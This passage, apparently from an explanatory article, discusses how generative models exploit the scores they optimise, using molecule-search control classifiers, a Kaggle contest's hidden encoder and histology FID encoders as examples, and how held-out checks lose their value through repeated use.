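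The hidden encoder affected the ranking of legitimate programs. The two encoders' FIDs had a rank correlation of 0.93 over all 1,675 final submissions, but only one submission was in the top five with both. Among the 500 legitimate submissions, ranks changed by 94.7 places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 500 items would differ by about 167 places on average, so the encoders' rankings of these programs differed considerably. Many of the programs were probably close in quality.

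Some of these changes may have occurred because teams tuned their programs to the public score. But two encoders can also produce different rankings without any tuning, and the contest did not measure how much the rankings would have differed in that case.

### Control scores for generated molecules

The same ambiguity led to a disagreement in chemistry. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, the 2019 paper that introduced AddCarbon, Renz and colleagues also tested programs that search for molecules likely to act on a chosen protein. These programs rely on a classifier to predict activity, because synthesising and testing every candidate would be slow and expensive. The researchers wanted to know whether the search was finding active molecules or exploiting the classifier's errors.

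They used data on three proteins and split the known molecules for each into two halves with the same share of active ones. They then trained three random forest classifiers, each of which scores a molecule by the share of its decision trees that classify it as active.

| Score | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised score | First half | The search tries to raise it |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Detects errors peculiar to one classifier |
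| Data control | Second half | Detects errors that come from the training molecules |

Three search programs each ran ten times per protein to raise the optimised score. That score rose further than both control scores, and the data control score sometimes stopped rising or fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, the gap from the optimised score was larger for the data control, which suggests that the choice of training molecules mattered more than the random seed. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting errors in the classifier, and advised stopping a search once the control scores level off.

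Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that this conclusion rests on the untested assumption that the three classifiers would agree about high-scoring molecules that no search had produced. To check, they held out 10% of the original molecules, trained the classifiers on the rest and compared the classifiers' scores on the held-out molecules.

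The classifiers already disagreed, and the difference between the optimised score and the data control score grew with the optimised score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, one of the proteins, the best molecules had optimised scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules of the same kind would therefore produce a large gap without exploiting anything.

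The researchers then calculated what control scores to expect during a search. For each generated molecule, they looked up original molecules with a similar optimised score and drew ten of their control scores at random. They took the middle 95% of all these draws as the expected range. The control scores in the searches never fell below that range, so the disagreement that existed before the searches was enough to explain the gap.

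This does not prove that the searches exploited nothing, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. Few of the original molecules had high scores, and in one dataset only 40 of the 842 molecules were active. To get smoother estimates, the researchers added close chemical variants of the molecules they had set aside. The more the control scores of the original molecules vary, the wider the expected range, and the more easily a moderate amount of exploitation could go unnoticed.

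They also repeated the searches in two settings where the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they used more decision trees and stopped each tree from making rules for one or two molecules. In the other, they used data on a different protein and divided it so that each half contained similar molecules. The gap between the optimised and control scores almost disappeared.

This supports their explanation, but they had also started the new searches from molecules like those the classifiers were trained on, rather than from a general collection as before. That change could partly explain the smaller gap.

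Many of the generated molecules were still poor, even when all three classifiers scored them highly. Some had long chains and repeated rings that chemists would not want in a drug. The control classifiers used the same molecular features and were trained on the same kind of data, so they could not penalise these faults.

Other researchers still regard exploitation as a serious problem. *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), from the drug-design company Iktos, states that generated molecules often turn out to be inactive in the laboratory, mostly because programs over-optimise their predicted scores. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes the risk as larger when a program optimises a score than when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules. But inactive molecules would also be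 common if the programs were only selecting molecules that a noisy classifier scored highly.

### Comparing the gap with its starting size

The exchange leads to a practical rule: evaluators should measure the gap between two scores before optimisation as well as after it. They should also compare outputs with the same optimised score. If S is the optimised score and C is the control score, the excess gap at a score of s is

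$$\mathbb{E}[S-C\mid S=s]_{\text{after}}-\mathbb{E}[S-C\mid S=s]_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the original molecules average 0.05 on both scores, and the generated ones average 0.55 on the optimised score and 0.18 on the control. The average gap has grown from 0 to 0.37, but whether this suggests exploitation depends on how the few original molecules with an optimised score of 0.55 score on the control. If they also average 0.18, the excess gap is zero. If they average 0.40, the excess gap is 0.22, and exploitation becomes a much better explanation.

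Noise in the scores can also produce a gap while quality improves. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 candidates by a noisy score, the winner averaged 4.6 in score and 2.3 in quality. A control score with its own independent noise would also average 2.3, leaving a gap of 2.3 even though the winner is far better than a typical candidate. A gap therefore means the optimised score is too high. A falling control score is stronger evidence of harm, provided the control is a reasonable measure of quality.

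The text-to-3D scores pass this test more clearly than the molecule scores do. CLIP B/16 scores real photographs 2.0 points higher than CLIP B/32 does. Objects optimised for LiT are a better comparison because they are also rendered, and the gap for them is 7.2 points. For objects optimised for B/16, the gap is 33.7 points. Disagreement between the two encoders can explain only a small part of that, so the optimisation must have exploited something specific to B/16.

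### Encoders with the same weaknesses

A held-out check is weaker if it resembles the score it is meant to check. In the text-to-3D experiment, objects optimised for one version of CLIP scored 24 to 31 points higher on the other version than on LiT. A likely reason is that the two versions of CLIP learned from the same captioned images.

Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (*HistoFID*, 2026) studied such similarities for microscope images of tissue. They altered 1,000 images in 25 ways and used six encoders to measure how far each alteration moved the Fréchet distance. For each encoder, they rescaled the results so that the least disruptive alteration scored 0 and the most disruptive 1.

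| Encoder | Effect of blur | Effect of strong JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| CONCH | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| UNI2-h | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Virchow2 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

The last four encoders all learned from tissue images with the same method, DINOv2, and three of them barely responded to blur. If a developer trained a generator on UNI2-h and the evaluator held out Virchow2, blurry images might score well on both. Inception, which learned from ordinary photographs, would be a better check for blur, although it was less sensitive to compression.

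The choice of encoder can also change which of two generators scores better. CytoSyn scored better than PixCell-256 with five of the six encoders and worse with the other. With CONCH, CytoSyn's distance was 1.42 times the distance between two sets of real images, against 2.52 times for PixCell-256, but with Inception and Phikon-v2 the two generators were close. An evaluator who held out only one encoder could therefore have reported a clear win for CytoSyn, a near tie or a loss.

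Test images can also overlap with an encoder's training data. The training data for the encoder Phikon-v2 included a widely used public archive of cancer images, so Bhat and colleagues used private images as their main reference and the archive only as a second comparison.

### How a held-out check wears out

Developers optimise a held-out score a little each time they use it to choose the best version of a method. Suppose a test has 100 objects, and every version succeeds on half of them on average. Chance moves a version's result by about 5 percentage points. If the versions' results vary independently, the best of 10 will score about 58%, the best of 100 about 63% and the best of 1,000 about 66%. On a new set of objects, the chosen version would score about 50%. Versions of one method usually succeed and fail on many of the same objects, so the real effect would be smaller.

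The Kaggle contest limited this kind of leak. Teams could submit as often as they liked and see the public score each time, but could enter only two submissions for the private score. In ordinary research, nobody counts how often developers look at a held-out score before they publish. The six-encoder average influenced MGFlow's settings in this way, even though no one trained on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 or CLIP.

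Developers can also build a published check into their method. *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) reused the text-to-3D test with the same 153 captions, optimising objects with its own version of CLIP B/16 and scoring them with CLIP B/32. Nothing suggests that its developers tuned their method to B/32, but anyone using the test now knows in advance which encoder will score the results. Developers of image generators have already begun to train on more encoders, which leaves evaluators with fewer to hold out. One rival method in the MGFlow paper's text-to-image comparison trained on ten.

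Keeping an encoder secret delays this problem, but it also stops outsiders from reproducing the scores or checking them for mistakes. The Kaggle organisers kept NASNet secret until the contest ended, then named it and released the generated images and the code for MiFID. Other researchers could then examine the results, but a new contest would need a different hidden encoder.
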